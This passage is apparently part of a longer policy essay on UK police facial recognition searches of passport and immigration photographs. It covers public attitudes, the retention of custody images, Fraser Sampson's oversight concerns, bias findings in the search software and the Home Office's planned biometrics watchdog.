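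The wording probably helped, because the researchers first described retrospective recognition as a comparison with "a database of images of individuals the police are interested in", and very few passport holders fit that description. They didn't ask how people would feel about police routinely searching passport photos, or for which crimes. In focus groups, many people assumed that police already used these photos. One participant imagined "an Argos catalogue of everybody's face", referring to a British retailer's thick catalogue. Some saw this sharing as necessary for security, while the ICO report describes others as showing "resignation rather than actual support".

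The higher figure for immigration records also needs careful interpretation. Most people in a UK sample hold or could hold a British passport, but far fewer have a photograph in the immigration set, so some respondents may have found it easier to accept searches of other people's faces. Many of the people in the immigration set have left the country, so a survey of UK residents could not reach them.

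In January 2025, the Home Office asked 3,920 adults and older teenagers in England and Wales about retrospective facial recognition. 81% thought it always or usually acceptable (36% always, 45% usually), and only 1% thought it never acceptable. But the scenario involved "a police database of images" and didn't mention passports, so the result is good evidence that people accept searches of custody images but weak evidence about wider searches. In a separate question, 91% accepted retrospective recognition for murder and 83% for burglary, theft and robbery, which the survey grouped together. The public seems less troubled than Sampson by its use against theft, at least when police search their own pictures.

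The same survey gives some support to his claim that police need public trust before using facial recognition. Among people who trusted the police completely, 81% supported police use of the technology, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all, though this doesn't prove that trust produces support. Support may also rest on a misunderstanding of the rules. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a study carried out with the campaign group Liberty in June 2025, found significant gaps in public awareness of how little the technology is regulated. In Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026), a poll the group commissioned, more than four in ten said police should use the technology only once laws are in place to regulate it.

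Majority comfort is evidence about policing by consent, and on that question it favours the government more than Sampson's warnings would suggest. But it can't replace individual consent. If all 45 million passport holders felt as the ICO's sample did, more than 14 million would be neutral, unsure or uncomfortable, and the other 31 million could not agree on their behalf. Human rights law protects them by requiring the state to justify the intrusion, whatever most others think of it. A passport holder who objects to a search can't veto it, but she is entitled to know what crime the police were investigating and why they could not identify the suspect without searching her photograph.

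## Accountability: who authorises the searches and who checks them

Nobody notifies every passport holder when police search their photographs, so someone else has to check these searches on their behalf. Accountability depends on who may approve a search, who outside the police and the Home Office can see that it took place, and who can stop misuse.

Sampson told Computer Weekly that he wanted oversight clear enough for people with questions to "know where to go". For example, if a child went missing and police could switch on facial recognition across a town's linked cameras, he thought they might have to explain why they hadn't done so. But he also asked how anyone would know that police had used it only during the search, and what they did with it afterwards.

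### The custody images

Custody images were Sampson's best evidence that existing checks did not work. In the RMC case, two people whom the Metropolitan Police had arrested but never prosecuted challenged the force for keeping their photographs. One was a woman accused of assaulting a community support officer, and the other was a boy arrested at 12 on suspicion of rape. In 2012 the High Court held that keeping the photographs breached their right to private life, because the force's policy hardly distinguished them from convicted people. The judges gave the police months, not years, to revise the policy, and did not order a mass deletion. In 2017 the Home Office let unconvicted people apply to have their images deleted.

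More than ten years after the ruling, Sampson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that probably several million of these images remained. He rejected the excuse that images could not be deleted from the database in bulk, and cited *Catt v UK* (2019), a case about an elderly peace campaigner whom police had recorded in a database on extremism. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use the difficulty to justify keeping what is in it. Police in Northern Ireland did not have the problem, Sampson said, probably because of their IT, though they are a single force, whereas England and Wales have 43.

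Sampson thought habit was as much to blame as software. On every visit, he found forces treating biometric records as if there were three categories, "deleted, retained, and not deleted". He would point out that they had retained anything they had not deleted, and that they needed a lawful purpose for keeping it. Some forces in Yorkshire and the Humber gave people leaving custody a pack explaining how to apply for deletion, while most forces he visited referred them to a website. He had some sympathy for officers who feared deleting the one photograph in three million that later mattered. But he knew of no research on whether records that police should have deleted had helped to solve crimes.

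Estimates of the backlog vary widely. Wilding and Hymas wrote that the database included hundreds of thousands of people who were never charged or were cleared in court, far fewer than Sampson's several million. Computer Weekly reported that in February 2022 Lee Freeman, who led on records management for the police chiefs, warned colleagues about the "potentially unlawful retention" of an estimated 19 million images. That is roughly the size of the whole national collection, so he presumably meant images that nobody had properly reviewed, including those of convicted people. If police can't say how many images they hold unlawfully, others can't easily check whether they are deleting them.

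If police had still not put things right ten years after losing in court, Sampson asked, how could the public trust what they proposed to do with technology that would reveal far more? Passport photographs differ from custody images in that the Passport Office holds them lawfully and has no duty to delete them. But the police and the Home Office would mostly have to hold themselves to a promise to search them only after serious crimes. When they had to follow such a rule on custody images and found it inconvenient, they did not fully comply. As a result, someone whom police released without charge years ago can still appear on a candidate list.

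Sampson gave a smaller example from his own work. The software for national security cases could not amend a record, so if he and a chief officer agreed to keep someone's fingerprints for two years instead of five, the formal record still showed five.

### The Bill and the resignation

The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have removed some of this limited oversight. It would have transferred Sampson's biometrics work to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees powers such as phone tapping, and ended the government's duty to publish the surveillance camera code. Sampson doubted that the biometrics work needed to move, but he preferred a judge to a data regulator because his national security decisions were "quasi-judicial". He objected more strongly to the loss of the camera work, which no other body would take over and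 which would stop when the Bill took effect.

The government maintained that there was "already a comprehensive framework". Sampson replied that repeating this did not make it true, and that he had seen no evidence for leaving the work to other existing bodies. He told the committee that biometric surveillance does involve processing data, but so does almost everything else, and that by the same reasoning anything that used electricity would go to Ofgem, the energy regulator. The ICO had also avoided duplicating his office's guidance on public-space cameras, so abolishing the office would leave gaps in that guidance.

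For stored photographs, though, the loss of oversight would have been smaller than his criticism suggests. The camera code carried no penalties. Brian Plastow later pointed out, in *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*, that the biometrics commissioner's legal functions did not cover police use of images. The ICO can order a force to stop processing data and can fine it, powers Sampson did not have. The Bill would mainly have removed a specialist who visited forces, asked awkward questions and published the correspondence.

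Sampson commissioned the academics Pete Fussey and William Webster to study the Bill's effects. They concluded that it would weaken oversight of intrusive police surveillance, which had long been "overburdened and under-resourced". They also found no provision for continuing the commissioner's work to raise standards in how public bodies buy and use cameras. One interviewee said the Bill "just deals with extinction". The report adds detail to Sampson's case but little independent support, since he commissioned it and already held similar views.

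Sampson gave the Bill's timetable, not the passport plan, as his reason for resigning. When he agreed to stay until the Bill became law, he expected that to happen in May 2023, but by August the likely date had slipped to spring 2024 at the earliest. He wrote to Suella Braverman, the Home Secretary, that he was "unable to find a practical way" to continue in the two roles. Philp did not announce the passport plan until October, Sampson's last month in office.

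The Bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election, and the Labour government's own data legislation did not revive the plan to abolish the office. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the biometrics role was vacant for almost a year and the camera role from August 2024. There was therefore no surveillance camera commissioner to respond when campaigners published new figures on passport searches in August 2025. Webster, who had co-written the report on the Bill, took over both roles on 1 November 2025.

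### Passport searches without an announcement

The public learned of the passport searches only in January 2024, through a freedom of information request. The National Police Chiefs' Council told Wilding and Hymas that officers asked the Passport Office to authorise requests case by case. The Passport Office is part of the Home Office, which was urging police to use facial recognition more. The council did not mention any role for a judge or an outside regulator.

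The ICO said it was raising the matter with the Home Office "in light of this additional information", which suggests that it had not known all the facts. David Davis said the House of Commons should at least learn "precisely who authorised this and who carried it out". Tony Porter, who was surveillance camera commissioner when the searches began, said the government should be "putting this out there" and explaining why the searches were legitimate.

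It isn't clear whether Sampson knew that police were already searching passport photos. In October 2023 he spoke of such searches as something the government planned. He was willing to criticise the Home Office in public, so he would probably have mentioned the searches if he had known about them. This is only an inference, and he may have had reasons to keep quiet.

The rules in the Home Office's published guidance are sensible, but the same department writes them, applies them and holds the photographs. By contrast, police investigating a crime usually need approval from independent officials working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner before they can see records of whom a suspect has called, except in urgent cases.

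A similar arrangement would be practical for passport photographs. At the 2024 rate of about 38 searches a month, an independent office would consider fewer than two requests each working day. It could allow urgent searches to go ahead and review them afterwards. Approving every search of the Police National Database would be a much bigger job, and auditing a sample would probably do more good there.

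Big Brother Watch and Privacy International have begun a legal challenge to the searches of passport and immigration photographs. In its response to the government's consultation, Privacy International (2026) argued that the present "patchwork of laws" was inadequate. It said the first question should be whether police should use these technologies at all, or could use something less intrusive. The closest precedent is *Bridges* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The judges accepted that the police had a general power to use the cameras, but found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras.

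That reasoning could help the campaigners, particularly for the years before the public knew about the passport searches. People can't foresee how officials will use a power if they don't know that officials are using it. The government can answer that it now has published guidance, which limits discretion much more than the rules in *Bridges* did. Even if the campaigners won on this point, the Home Office could write better rules and resume the searches. South Wales Police revised its policy after *Bridges* and later went back to using live facial recognition.

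### What later checks found

In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's finding that the software behind the national search produced more false matches for Black and Asian people than for White people. Nobody had told the ICO, the regulator with the power to act, about the bias beforehand. The ICO's research had found that 53% of people chose accuracy as important in regulating police facial recognition, more than chose any other factor.

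Police also had a legal reason to take bias seriously. In *Bridges*, the judges criticised South Wales Police for not doing enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. A public body's equality duty requires it to make reasonable checks of its own rather than rely on a supplier's assurance. The ruling came five years before the public learned of the bias in the national system.

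According to the Home Office *Summary* of the test, police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias. This is plausible up to a point, because a wrong face on a candidate list does no harm if a careful operator rejects it. The Home Office still asked HMICFRS to inspect, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets standards for scientific work in criminal cases.

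The inspectors' findings in November 2026 make that confidence harder to accept. If some investigators treat a match as more than a lead, a biased list can lead to a biased arrest. *Facial recognition technology* (CaraComp, 2026) gives the number of searches at issue as 291,341. Even a small proportion of careless checks could affect many people, although not every search produces a match that police act on. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, advises police to record the checks they make before treating someone as a suspect. Without that record, a reviewer would struggle to tell whether an identification resulted from careful checks or luck.

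The ICO's audits of a sample of forces in England and Wales found mixed compliance with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In August 2026 the ICO called for clear senior oversight of the staff who use facial recognition. These audits and the inspection show that the existing system could find problems when someone looked. But HMICFRS can only recommend changes, and the ICO can't act on a fault that nobody reports to it.

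The Home Office says it has tested a replacement algorithm for retrospective searches and found it highly accurate and free of bias. Forces can begin using it in 2027. A better algorithm would leave fewer innocent people relying on a careful operator to rule them out, but someone would still have to decide which crimes justify searching passport photographs.

### The planned watchdog

When the Home Office announced its plans for a new law in November 2026, it described the existing requirements as spread across "a vast patchwork system". Three years earlier, under a different government, ministers had dismissed Sampson's complaints by calling the framework comprehensive. The government now largely agrees with him on this point.

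The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body that would take over and expand the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Sampson had no such means of enforcement. The government also promises a statutory code of practice and independent testing of police technology for bias.

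An injunction against a police force might do little to fix a problem with a passport search, because Home Office staff run those searches. The watchdog would need authority over the Home Office, which is creating it. The proposed law would cover "other public bodies" as well as the police, and these could include the Passport Office. The Home Office's press notice does not mention passport or immigration photographs.

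In his November statement as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Webster asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. The difference matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act. He also asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. Sampson had a staff of seven, which would be too few for a watchdog that had to audit 43 forces and the Home Office.

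Webster had earlier proposed that an independent regulator should approve high-risk uses in advance, according to Biometric Update's *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK commissioner tells policymakers*. A search through tens of millions of passport photographs is a strong candidate for such approval. An injunction can stop a force from repeating a mistake, but it comes too late for someone already arrested on a false match. Prior approval could prevent an unjustified search. A regulator that approves searches may be reluctant to criticise them later, so separate staff should audit them.

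The government is expanding police use of facial recognition before it has legislated for safeguards, which are to come in the Police Reform Bill. Silkie Carlo argued that if ministers took their consultation seriously, they would halt police use of the technology until it was over. Instead they funded more of it, including £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.
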